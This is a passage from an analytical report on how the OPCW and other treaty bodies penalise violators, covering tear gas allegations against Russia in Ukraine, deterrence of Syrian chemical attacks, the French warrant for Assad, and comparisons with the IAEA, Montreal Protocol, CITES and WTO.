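The grenade's origin is weak evidence by itself, because soldiers reuse captured weapons and both armies fly Mavic drones. The investigators' stronger evidence is the drone's launch point and a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a tear gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that Tarabrin called the post a fabrication from a defunct channel. The Secretariat's assessment makes careless handling of the files unlikely but does not establish who made the video. Even so, Ukraine's account is much more plausible than the alternative,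 in which Ukrainians gassed their own position and planted a video on a pro-Russian channel.

Two days after the report came out, Ukrainian prosecutors named Colonel Petr Popov, commander of Russia's 345th Air Assault Regiment, as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades near Illinka and Mariivka between September 2024 and January 2025. Popov has not stood trial, and Ukraine may never be able to arrest him.

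On 25 November, the EU joined 34 countries in urging Russia to end its use of tear gas in the war, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026), though Vivdych counts 35 countries. Both counts are lower than the 45 states that put questions to Russia about Navalny in 2021 and the 48 that sponsored the collective measures against Syria.

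Paragraph 20 has therefore led to Russia being named as the culprit, but in a report by Ukraine, its opponent in the war. A government that distrusts Ukraine can accept everything the Secretariat wrote and still reject Ukraine's conclusion.

### Proposals for an OPCW investigation

Governments and outside experts have suggested several ways to get a more independent finding. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a 2024 commentary by Lennie Phillips and Gareth Williams for the London defence think tank, reviews those already available under the Convention:

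- **Questions under Article IX.** States had already put such questions to Russia about riot control agents in October 2023, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 104th Session of the Executive Council*. Russia's record in the Navalny case gives little reason to expect a useful answer.
- **A challenge inspection inside Ukraine.** Ukraine apparently cannot request one on its own territory, but another member could. Inspectors would need a ceasefire to work safely at the front.
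- **An investigation of alleged use.** Phillips and Williams read the Verification Annex as allowing inspectors to supervise sampling without going to the site. The OPCW did something similar in Libya in 2018, when a team in The Hague watched by satellite as others took samples. Russia would certainly object.
- **A request for assistance under Article X.** A member can make one if it believes that someone has used riot control agents against it as a method of warfare. The OPCW must then investigate, and the Council decides by simple majority whether to send further aid.
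- **A fact-finding mission for Ukraine.** The Director-General could create it on his or her own authority, as Üzümcü did for Syria in 2014. It could look at many incidents over a long period without waiting for a new request each time.

A fact-finding mission would be a better way to examine thousands of small attacks than separate visits. But if it followed the Syrian model, it would establish only that someone had used a chemical weapon, not who. An investigation of alleged use could go a little further by reporting evidence of the weapon's origin.

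The OPCW would need a new mandate, like the one Ukraine requested in July 2025, to issue a finding that names the attacker. Arias said only the members could grant one. At the Council's March 2026 session, Ukraine (2026) again called for "full attribution and accountability". In November its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, urged members to set up an effective way of identifying those responsible and said that Russia's violations should affect its status in the organisation.

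Outside government, FDD's *Russia's Alleged Use of Chemical Weapon To Murder Alexei Navalny* (2026) called for an OPCW investigation inside Russia, with inspections of suspected weapons facilities. FDD wanted members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refused access. But as of early December 2026, no state appears to have put a draft decision on attribution in Ukraine to a vote in either the Council or the Conference.

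### Four lost elections

Members have instead penalised Russia informally, by refusing to elect it to the Council. Russia lost in November 2023, 2024 and 2025. It lost again on 24 November 2026, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukraine won a seat in 2023 and kept it in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council for 2026-2028*. Council terms begin in May, so Russia cannot return until May 2028, after an absence of at least four years.

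A Council seat is most valuable to a state that fears an accusation, because a decision needs 28 votes in favour and an accused member can withhold one by abstaining. Without a seat, Russia loses that vote to another state. Otherwise, little changes for Russia. It keeps its vote in the Conference and can still propose decisions and request inspections. Tarabrin also addressed the Council in October 2025, although Russia had no seat.

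Russia's election defeats resemble one part of Syria's penalty, the loss of the right to stand for the Council, but they did not require a finding or a two-thirds vote on compliance. This also makes them weaker as a penalty, because states do not have to explain their votes in an election, so Russia can attribute its defeat to politics. Syria had a list of measures to complete, but no one has told Russia what it would have to do to win a seat again.

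According to Sputnik, Tarabrin complained after the 2026 vote that states with common military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council. He evidently meant NATO members and their partners. More than a third of the 41 seats is at least 14, which is enough to block a decision but only half the number needed to pass one.

He had a stronger case when he said that the result departed from the principles of the Convention. Article VIII gives Eastern Europe five seats and says that one of them should "as a rule" go to the state with the most significant chemical industry in the region, which is almost certainly Russia. The elections were lawful, because "as a rule" permits exceptions and the article also lets the region weigh other factors. But Russia has lost four times in a row, which looks more like a policy of excluding it than an exception.

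### Counting the votes

Any 14 Council members can stop a demand on Russia by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Even if all 15 members from the Western and Eastern European groups supported a demand, its sponsors would still need the votes of 13 of the 26 members from Africa, Asia and Latin America.

They managed this against Syria in July 2020. Twenty-nine members voted for the deadline, and since Russia then held one of the 15 Western and Eastern European seats, at least 15 of the votes must have come from other regions. Those 15 votes, with all 15 Western and Eastern European seats in favour, would give 30 today. Three defections would defeat the demand, and Russia can offer undecided governments far more than Syria could, including arms, grain and energy.

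Abstentions don't count in the Conference, so the result depends on how many states are willing to vote no. If the 46 states that voted for Russia in the election also opposed its suspension, 92 would have to support it. No Conference vote on Syria has reached that number, and the highest was 87, for Syria's suspension in 2021.

The election figures suggest that a vote to suspend Russia could be extremely close. Tarabrin complained that the voting formula had forced Russia and its friends to vote for their opponents too, according to the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti. This implies that each ballot had to carry two names, one for each vacant seat. The totals of 117, 111 and 46 are consistent with this, because they add up to 274, or two names on each of 137 ballots. On that reading, 46 states voted for Russia and 91 did not. If the same 137 states divided the same way over suspension,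 the motion would fail by one vote.

This is only an illustration, since an election is not a vote on compliance. A government may vote for Russia because it wants a large chemical producer on the Council, or in exchange for Russian support elsewhere, and still be unwilling to publicly defend the use of chemical weapons. Only 15 states voted against suspending Syria. If only the 27 states that FDD classed as adverse voters in 2021 opposed suspending Russia, 54 votes in favour would be enough. But some of the 91 states that preferred Poland and Estonia would surely abstain in a vote to penalise Russia.

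The Council is therefore the harder obstacle. The Conference could bypass it by recommending collective measures or referring the case to the UN. But the governments most willing to restrict trade with Russia have already done so, and Russia could veto any sanctions in the Security Council. Suspension would at least take away rights that the OPCW itself controls.

### Does the OPCW punish only weak members?

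The OPCW's record leaves it open to the accusation that it treats powerful states more leniently. The Conference suspended Syria, a poor country at war with few allies, but has not suspended Russia, a nuclear power. FDD correctly argues that Russia has faced "no meaningful penalties or accountability" through the OPCW. It weakens its case, however, by stating that the OPCW confirmed Russia's use of banned chemicals, when the organisation confirmed only which chemicals were present.

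Differences in the evidence partly explain why the OPCW has treated Russia differently from Syria. In Syria, investigators could often narrow the suspects to the side that flew helicopters. In Ukraine, both armies have small drones and can get grenades. No outsider could examine the scene at Navalny's prison. But these difficulties don't explain the response to the Salisbury case, where a judge was sure beyond reasonable doubt that two Russian agents had carried out the attack.

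Lack of access is an even weaker explanation. Assad's government also kept the OPCW's investigators out, but they could build their first cases from abroad because members had voted to give them a mandate for Syria. Ukraine offers far better access, yet members have given the Secretariat no such mandate there. The lack of an OPCW finding against Russia is therefore partly the members' own choice, so it cannot fully justify their inaction.

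The more serious reply is that a failed vote could do harm. Russia would present the defeat as an acquittal, even if most of the Council had abstained out of caution. Other governments might conclude that a state with enough friends can use tear gas in war without consequences. If the motion passed, Russia might leave the Convention, and inspectors would then lose their right to visit its chemical plants.

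These risks apply mainly if sponsors put forward a motion for suspension without preparation. They can count votes beforehand, and a first defeat need not be final. In October 2018 the budget for attribution failed in the Council by one vote, but the Conference passed it the following month. Doing nothing also carries risks. Phillips and Williams asked in 2024 whether the OPCW could remain credible if its findings in Ukraine led to no further action.

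Russia's power has protected it, though less directly than in the Security Council. Russia has no veto at the OPCW and no longer has a vote on its Executive Council, but other governments are reluctant to vote against it, and its accusers are reluctant to find out how many would. Its accusers could start with a smaller step than suspension, such as an Executive Council decision asking Russia to answer the Illinka report by a fixed date. That would need the same 28 votes as any other demand, but cautious governments could support it much more easily because they would not have to declare Russia guilty.

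## Whether naming and penalties changed behaviour

Chemical attacks in Syria largely stopped in April 2018. OPCW members voted eleven weeks later to let the organisation name attackers, and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Both steps came too late to have stopped the attacks, but either might have discouraged the Syrian government from resuming them.

### Two counts of the attacks in Syria

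*Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, reviewed 498 reports of chemical attacks, accepted 336 and sorted those into three grades by strength of evidence. The lowest grade (124 attacks) required one highly reliable source or two independent secondary sources. The middle grade (101 attacks) required two highly reliable sources or three secondary ones, and the top grade (111 attacks) required three highly reliable sources or confirmation by an international body.

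Researchers also have to decide what counts as one attack. Lütkefend and Schneider (2020), in *Methodology*, suggest treating munitions that land within 1,000 metres and two hours of each other as a single attack. When the details are missing, they merge possible attacks into one, which lowers the total.

The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026) counts fewer attacks, with 217 by the government and five by Islamic State up to February 2024. The government's attacks killed 1,514 people and injured 11,080. More than three-quarters of the dead, 1,144 people, died at Ghouta in August 2013, according to SNHR figures in *Treize ans après le massacre chimique de la Ghouta* (Saloum, 2026).

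The two counts nearly agree for the period before 27 September 2013, when the Security Council ordered Syria to disarm, with 37 attacks on the Berlin list and 33 on SNHR's. They diverge after that. Different standards of evidence may explain much of the gap, because the Berlin total drops to 212 without the attacks it grades lowest for evidence. Both attribute about 98 per cent of attacks to the government, but the Berlin researchers use SNHR as a source, so the counts are not independent.

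### Attacks by year

The table uses the list in Schneider and Lütkefend, which ends in January 2019. The third column leaves out the lowest grade.

| Year | All accepted attacks | Two higher grades only | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | 2 | First recorded attack, 23 December |
| 2013 | 35 | 25 | Ghouta attack; Syria joins the Convention |
| 2014 | 88 | 52 | OPCW creates the Fact-Finding Mission |
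| 2015 | 98 | 63 | Security Council creates the Joint Investigative Mechanism, August |
| 2016 | 55 | 37 | Mechanism blames the government for three attacks |
| 2017 | 36 | 23 | American missile strike, April; Mechanism closes, November |
| 2018 | 21 | 10 | Last attack on the list, 7 April; American, British and French strikes, 14 April; Conference creates the power to attribute, June |

Attacks peaked in 2015 by either measure. The decline that year began before the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism on 7 August. The list has 30 attacks in May, 12 in June and seven in July, as a rebel offensive in Idlib province ended.

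Being named did not stop the government either. By the end of October 2016 the Mechanism had blamed it for three attacks. The list attributes 82 more to the government over the next 17 months, including the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun.

Attacks became more frequent after the Mechanism closed in November 2017, with 23 in less than five months, compared with 16 in the previous seven months. The investigators may have been restraining the government until then. But 20 of the 23 attacks took place around Damascus, where government forces were about to crush the opposition enclave of Eastern Ghouta, and that campaign explains the increase at least as well.

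The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase on 7 April 2017, three days after the Khan Shaykhun attack. The next attack on the list came 15 days later, and 39 followed within a year. None of the 39 is listed as a sarin attack, so the strike may have deterred sarin attacks but not chlorine attacks. The evidence for this is weak, because sarin attacks were already rare. The list has only one between September 2013 and November 2016, and it is in the lowest grade.

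On 14 April 2018, a week after the chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, Britain and France struck several Syrian government sites. Schneider and Lütkefend found no confirmed chemical attack after Douma, though the United States later concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine in Latakia province in May 2019. GPPi's count of chemical attacks in Syria had risen to 349 by May 2020, but its researchers were still adding earlier incidents, so the increase does not show that attacks had resumed on any scale.

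### Why the attacks stopped

Any explanation of the decline has to account for how suddenly the attacks stopped. The yearly totals make the decline look gradual because they don't show that the 21 attacks in 2018 took place in just over three months, a much faster rate than in 2017.

Poorer reporting is the least convincing explanation. The doctors and rescue workers who had documented attacks fled or fell silent as the government retook territory, but the government had little reason to gas areas it already held. In the north-west, which the opposition still controlled, monitoring groups could work fairly freely and take evidence across the border to Turkey. Some of the best-documented cases on the list came from this region, so a long series of attacks there would probably have come to light.

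Fear of being named by the OPCW also doesn't explain the timing well, because its members gave it the power to attribute attacks only after the attacks had stopped. The government might still have worried about future investigations, but the Joint Investigative Mechanism's findings had not stopped its attacks in 2016 and 2017.

The government's military gains are a stronger explanation. Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the government used chlorine mainly to terrorise civilians in opposition areas until they fled or turned against the rebels. They count 58 chlorine attacks by government forces during the Idlib offensive of 2015, only three on places that the two sides were fighting over. Most fell on towns behind the front line, even as the army was retreating.

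In Eastern Ghouta, rescue workers counted 19 chlorine attacks among more than 23,000 projectiles. Survivors described a widespread fear of gas, and residents pressed the rebels to negotiate. Douma surrendered the day after the attack of 7 April 2018, which gave the government victory in the campaign where it had used most of that year's chemical weapons.

Reduced military need cannot fully explain the decline in chemical attacks, because the war was not over. Government forces fought major offensives in and around Idlib in 2019 and early 2020 without returning to regular chlorine attacks. The comparison with 2015 is imperfect, since the army was losing then but was advancing with Russian air support in 2019. Still, if military need alone had driven the attacks, there should have been more of them during some of the later fighting.

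The missile strikes may have changed behaviour. Schneider and Lütkefend conclude that they restored deterrence, and the pattern of attacks is consistent with this. After the first strike, which was a response to a sarin attack, there were no more confirmed sarin attacks. Chlorine attacks almost ceased after the second, which was a response to a chlorine attack. By then the United States, Britain and France had also made clear that they would respond militarily to any further use, including of chlorine.

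But the paper dates from only ten months after the second strike, and Douma had surrendered six days before that strike. Dates alone cannot separate the effects of two events so close together. Most plausibly, victory around Damascus removed the immediate reason for chlorine attacks, and the threat of more strikes helped keep them from returning in Idlib. How much each contributed remains uncertain.

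If the strikes had this effect, governments achieved it without an OPCW finding. The United States attacked the airbase more than six months before the Joint Investigative Mechanism blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and the three allies struck before OPCW inspectors reached Douma.

The effect of the April 2021 suspension is even harder to assess, because attacks had almost stopped three years earlier and a ceasefire had largely frozen the front in Idlib since March 2020. The absence of attacks afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the penalty worked. *Syria's chemical weapons victims* (Ali, 2026) reports that SNHR's count of government attacks was still 217 when Assad fell in December 2024. The government did not use chemical weapons even in its last days, but it collapsed in less than two weeks, which left it little time to do so.

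### Russia after Salisbury

Penalties appear to have worked less well against Russia. Alexei Navalny's poisoning in 2020, the allegations of tear gas attacks in Ukraine, and the epibatidine finding after Navalny's death all came after the expulsions and sanctions over Salisbury.

FDD's *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021) argued that President Putin had evidently not received the message that using chemical weapons is unacceptable. If Russia was responsible for the 2020 poisoning, the earlier penalties were not enough to prevent it, but that doesn't show that they had no effect.

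Nobody knows how many attacks Russia would have carried out without the penalties. An assassination that officials considered and abandoned leaves no public trace, and the known poisonings are too few to show a change in frequency.

Penalties may also have changed where Russia was willing to use nerve agents. Other governments do not appear to have publicly accused it of another nerve agent attack on NATO territory since 2018. Expelling intelligence officers could have made such attacks harder, and the Kremlin may have wanted to avoid more expulsions. But the lack of accusations is also weak evidence, because such attacks were rare before 2018 and Navalny, the best-known later victim, was poisoned in Russia.

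Investigators also linked the Salisbury and 2020 poisonings to different Russian agencies. Skripal, the target in Salisbury, was a retired spy living abroad, while Navalny, poisoned in 2020, was a political rival at home. A government that sees an opponent as a threat to its survival may accept consequences that would deter it from killing a former spy.

The penalties were also slow and fairly mild, so their failure to prevent a second poisoning does not show whether faster and heavier ones would have worked. The effect of penalties is no easier to judge in Ukraine. Western countries imposed far broader sanctions on Russia after its invasion in 2022, and an extra penalty for using tear gas would add little to them.

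The OPCW has not tried penalising Russia either. In April 2021 the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) urged the OPCW's Executive Council to give Russia a 90-day deadline like the one it gave Syria. FDD counted 17 Council members among the 59 states that had just condemned the Navalny poisoning, so the proposal would have needed 11 more votes to reach the required 28.

### The French case against Assad

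Courts can penalise individuals, but they take longer. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *The OPCW Provides the Next Opening for States to Advance Accountability*, the UN body that collects evidence on Syria, including evidence from the OPCW, supports national war crimes units. But the body's files are useful only if a court takes up a case.

Russia and China blocked referral to the International Criminal Court in 2014. EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* lists France, Germany and Sweden as countries where prosecutors might bring charges over chemical attacks under universal jurisdiction, which lets national courts try certain grave crimes committed abroad. Syrian campaigners have also proposed a special court for such attacks (SCM, *Exceptional Chemical Weapons Tribunal Website FAQs*, 2023), but states do not appear to have created one.

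The French case has gone furthest. On 14 November 2023 French judges issued a warrant for Assad for complicity in crimes against humanity and war crimes. The warrant concerned the August 2013 attacks on Douma and Eastern Ghouta (International Commission of Jurists, *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice*, 2025). The Paris Court of Appeal upheld it on 26 June 2024, and the prosecutor-general appealed immediately (Lemos, *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity*, 2025).

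France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, annulled the warrant on 25 July 2025. Assad was still president when the judges issued it, and the court held that a sitting head of state has personal immunity from foreign prosecution, even for war crimes and crimes against humanity. According to JURIST's *France court overturns arrest warrant against former Syria president Bashar Al-Assad*, the court rejected the arguments that such crimes fall outside a president's official functions and that the most fundamental rules of international law override the immunity.

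Personal immunity ends when a leader leaves office, but former leaders and other officials can still claim functional immunity for their official acts. On the same day, however, the court ruled that functional immunity does not apply to international crimes. That ruling came in a case against Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, in which FIDH was a party (FIDH, 2025). The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC) concludes from the two rulings that Assad can no longer rely on either kind of immunity for these crimes.

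The court's ruling still allowed a new warrant and a trial in his absence, PBS reports. French prosecutors asked for the warrant within days, and judges reportedly signed it before the end of July.

The rulings have mixed effects on deterrence. An official who helps with a chemical attack now has more reason to fear a French court. A president is safe from French courts while in office, which gives a leader responsible for such crimes another reason to stay in power. Mazen Darwish, whose organisation collected evidence for the case, told PBS that the decision would encourage other dictatorships.

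The French case does not depend on an OPCW attribution. Mohammad Katoub, Syria's representative to the OPCW, told Saloum that no international inquiry had ever set out to identify who carried out the Ghouta attack. The OPCW has therefore not attributed the deadliest chemical attack of the war, Ghouta, to anyone, and French investigators have had to establish responsibility themselves.

### Trials in Syria

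The fall of Assad's government made prosecutions inside Syria possible. AFP's *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026) reports that a Syrian court sentenced him on 11 August 2026 for atrocities during the civil war. It was the first such ruling under the new authorities, but a general conviction for atrocities does not show that judges have ruled on a chemical attack. In December, lawyers and human rights advocates were still calling for prosecutions over chemical weapons, according to Ali.

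One possible defendant, Ahmad Habib Ali, is already in custody. The Interior Ministry announced his arrest on 15 July 2026 and says the former colonel was responsible for storing sarin and producing chemicals. *Arrest of Ahmad Habib, key step in chemical weapons accountability* (Jairoudieh, 2026) quotes SNHR's director, Fadel Abdulghany, as saying that Ali belonged to the programme's leadership. Ali could help investigators trace orders up the chain of command if he gives evidence voluntarily and they can check it.

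*Fair-trial shortcomings in Syria's transitional justice process* (2026) reports problems in Syria's courts. SJAC, which published it, has monitored several trials of people linked to the former government and has helped prosecutors find witnesses. Assad's defenders could easily dismiss an unfair conviction, and foreign governments might hesitate to hand over suspects or evidence, especially when defendants can face the death penalty.

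OPCW findings can help prosecutors, but prosecutors still have much to prove. The Investigation and Identification Team needs only reasonable grounds for its findings, and it has mostly identified an air force, an airbase or a unit rather than individuals. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, argues that prosecutors should charge a detainee with chemical weapons crimes only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. He told Ali that prosecutors must connect samples, medical records and survivors' testimony with military orders and unit records.

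As of early December 2026, no court appears to have convicted anyone of a chemical attack in Syria on the basis of an OPCW finding. The documents Syria's new authorities have handed over may still show who gave the orders, if officers wrote them down and nobody destroyed the records.

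## Treaty bodies that can impose material costs

Syria lost no money, trade or aid through its suspension. Some other treaty bodies can impose such losses. They can withhold something they supply or control, such as technical aid, or authorise or recommend penalties for their members to impose, such as trade bans. A body can cut off its own aid without waiting for anyone else to act. Penalties imposed by members can usually do an offender much more damage, but only if enough members are willing to impose them.

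### Nuclear aid and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Its founders expected it to store nuclear material and distribute it to members, so several of the penalties in its Statute are ones that a supplier could impose.

When IAEA inspectors report a breach, the Director General sends the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not fully comply within a reasonable time, the Board can, by a simple majority of those voting, suspend aid and call for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference of all members can suspend a member's rights,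 but only for persistent violations, on the Board's recommendation and with two-thirds of the votes cast. The IAEA appears never to have suspended a member's rights this way.

The IAEA Board's voting rule lets it act much more easily than the OPCW's Council can. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. If it had needed two-thirds of all its members, as the OPCW's Council does, the motion would have required 24 votes and failed.

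The IAEA has also cut aid to Iran. In December 2006 the Security Council restricted nuclear assistance to Iran after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium, which can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. In March 2007 the IAEA Board halted or limited 22 of the agency's 55 projects involving Iran. Iran lost some training and equipment but continued to enrich uranium.

The power to recall material is also limited, because most countries buy reactor fuel from companies or other governments rather than from the IAEA. The IAEA does own a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, for members whose normal supply fails. A state with an unresolved safeguards breach cannot buy from the reserve.

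The IAEA depends on the Security Council for heavier penalties. The Statute requires the Board to report a breach to the Council but sets no deadline. In June 2026, a year after its finding on Iran, the Board demanded access for inspectors and an account of Iran's near-weapons-grade uranium but did not refer Iran to the Council, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). It reported Iran that September, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

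### Trade and funding under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has 198 parties, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A Multilateral Fund, financed mainly by richer members, helps developing countries switch to other chemicals. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $360 million in new contributions, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

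Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), a case can begin when another member complains, the treaty's secretariat raises a possible breach, or a state reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. A committee of ten members examines the facts and causes and makes a recommendation, which no state involved in the case may help write. The yearly Meeting of the Parties then decides, normally by consensus. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the Meeting's options as assistance, cautions, and suspension of specific rights, including those concerning trade and funding.

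In November 2025 the parties suspended a member's trading rights for the first time, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37*. The member was North Korea, which had exceeded its limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals used mainly in refrigeration and air conditioning. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* gives the figures in tonnes weighted by how much damage each chemical does to the ozone layer:

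| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.9 | 21.61 | 50.7 | 51.43 |

The limits for 2021 and 2023 came from North Korea's own plan for returning to compliance. The excess in 2021 was trivial, but North Korea was supposed to have stopped production by 2023 and had barely reduced it. The parties banned all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other members until it returns to compliance or they decide otherwise.

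The penalty fits the breach unusually well because the treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. North Korea's net imports in 2024 were about 30 tonnes, or 58 per cent of its consumption. If suppliers obey the ban, consumption should fall well below the limit. But the ban does not restrict domestic production, and might even encourage it. It also depends on other governments to stop shipments.

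The parties were slow to act. An earlier decision published by the Ozone Secretariat put North Korea's consumption in 2013 at 90.6 tonnes, above its limit of 78.0. The suspension came 12 years later.

The parties used money to influence a much more powerful state in the 1990s. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), an older and more damaging group of chemicals, by the treaty's deadline. The parties supported international funding to help it stop, tied payments to Russia's reporting and limited where it could export CFCs. Russia objected to the export limits but accepted the aid, and it ended CFC production in 2000. The funding probably mattered more than the export limits, because Russia needed help to close or convert its factories.

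### Wildlife trade bans

CITES, the 1973 treaty on international trade in endangered species, uses permits to control trade in protected animals and plants. Its Standing Committee, a smaller group of member governments, handles most compliance cases between full conferences. If a country breaks the rules or does not enforce them, the committee can recommend that all members stop trading with it in one species or in every species the treaty covers. The committee seeks consensus, but a simple majority is enough if members vote. Under one procedure in a CITES resolution, the committee acts only after the secretariat has failed to resolve the problem and the country has had a chance to respond.

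Members usually follow these recommendations, although CITES has no inspectors at their borders. Customs officers already check permits for wildlife shipments, so a government can apply a suspension by refusing those shipments. Governments had no existing system for applying all of the OPCW's 2023 recommendation on Syria, which also covered unlisted dual-use equipment.

On 27 March 2023 the CITES secretariat told members to suspend commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species. Mexico had failed to stop illegal fishing for the totoaba, a protected fish whose swim bladder fetches high prices in China, and the secretariat had found its protection plan inadequate. Totoaba nets also drown vaquitas, small porpoises of which only about ten remained. The threat to exports such as crocodile leather led Mexico to submit a stronger plan, and the suspension ended on 13 April, after 17 days. The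 stronger plan is not evidence that illegal fishing stopped.

The committee was less willing to act against Cambodia, which exports long-tailed macaques for laboratory research. The CITES secretariat recommended a suspension because five of the country's six registered breeding facilities reported births that were "disproportionately high relative to what is considered biologically possible", according to Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025). Such figures suggest that traders were passing off wild monkeys as captive-bred. The committee rejected the suspension. The campaign group Rise for Animals, in *CITES sides with industry*, cites a report that countries buying the monkeys were largely responsible for the rejection. The group has a clear interest in the outcome, but buyers do have an incentive to oppose a trade ban, because they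 have to enforce it and it hurts them too.

### Retaliation through the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) authorises members to penalise one another. If a country loses a trade dispute and does not comply with the ruling within a reasonable time, the winner can ask to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The members grant the request unless they all, including the winner, agree to reject it, so approval is almost automatic. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the value of the harm.

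In October 2019 the WTO let the United States impose penalties on almost $7.5 billion of European trade a year over subsidies to the aircraft maker Airbus, the largest award in the WTO's history. The United States put tariffs of 10 per cent on European aircraft and 25 per cent on goods such as wine, cheese and whisky. A year later the European Union won the right to retaliate on about $4 billion of trade over American subsidies to Boeing. The two sides agreed in 2021 to suspend the tariffs for five years.

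The same right is of little use to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling and asked to retaliate on $3.4 billion of trade a year. Arbitrators allowed $21 million. Its tariffs could not have hurt the American economy and would mostly have made its own imports more expensive. The WTO therefore let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead, but it has made little use of this and the restrictions remained.

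The system's weak point was the Appellate Body, which hears appeals. Members appoint its seven judges by consensus, and three must hear each case. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, arguing that the judges had exceeded their powers. By 11 December 2019 only one judge was left. Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, so the losing side can now prevent retaliation by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it the next month over its steel and aluminium tariffs. Some members, including the European Union, China, Japan and Britain, have agreed to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration, but the United States has not joined.

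The WTO's founders made penalties almost impossible to block, but let any member block the appointment of judges. Russia similarly used its vetoes to close the Joint Investigative Mechanism.

The Security Council also made a penalty hard to block when it endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

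### Why the OPCW has little to withhold

The table compares the main penalties and who applies them.

| Body | What triggers a penalty | Who decides | What the body can withhold | What members can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | State does not correct a breach | Majority of Board members voting | Technical aid; access to its fuel reserve | UN sanctions, if the Security Council orders them |
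| Montreal Protocol | State does not return to compliance | Meeting of the Parties, normally by consensus | Money from the Multilateral Fund | Ban on trade in the chemicals concerned |
| CITES | State breaks or does not enforce trade rules | Standing Committee, by majority if consensus fails | Little of material value | Ban on wildlife trade |
| WTO | State does not comply with a ruling | Approved unless all members object | Little of material value | Tariffs by the country that won |
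| OPCW | State misses a Council deadline, or causes serious damage to the treaty's purpose | Conference, with prior Council action for a suspension | Votes, Council seats and offices | Trade restrictions, if members choose to apply them |

The OPCW has used two kinds of penalty on Syria. In 2021 it suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, which it could do itself, but Syria lost little as a result. In 2023 it asked members to stop certain trade with Syria, which was worth more than the votes and offices, though members were free to refuse.

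The OPCW's main work is inspection, which an offender would be happy to lose. It also offers members training, laboratory support and help protecting themselves against chemical attacks. Withholding this help would hurt some poorer countries, but it would make little difference to Russia, and it could leave civilians in the offending country less safe. Chemical companies and governments own the chemicals and plants that members want to buy, and the OPCW has no large fund to help pay for them.

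The Conference might be able to go a little further than it did in 2021. Article XI of the Convention gives members a right to take part in the exchange of chemicals, equipment and technical information for peaceful purposes. The Conference can suspend members' rights, so it could arguably suspend this one. The offender could then no longer complain that others refused to trade with it. But the suspension would not necessarily oblige other members to stop selling to it, whereas under the Montreal Protocol decision on North Korea, "no such trade will be permissible".

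### Whether strong penalties drive states away

Governments may refuse to join a treaty with strong penalties, or leave it when they face a penalty. In June 1994 the IAEA's Board suspended non-medical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspections, and North Korea left the agency three days later. In December 2011 Canada announced its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, when it was far above its emissions target. The protocol required a state that missed its target to make up the shortfall later, plus 30 per cent. Canada's environment minister said meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The 2015 Paris Agreement has a compliance committee that is expressly "non-punitive".

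These examples show that a penalty is weak if a state can escape it by leaving the treaty and lose little by doing so. Members can make leaving less attractive by restricting trade with states outside the treaty. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries that have not accepted its rules, which gave importers and exporters a reason to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bars members from trading Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. Such restrictions work best when outsiders need to buy from members or sell to them, because a state that can make everything it needs at home has less to lose.

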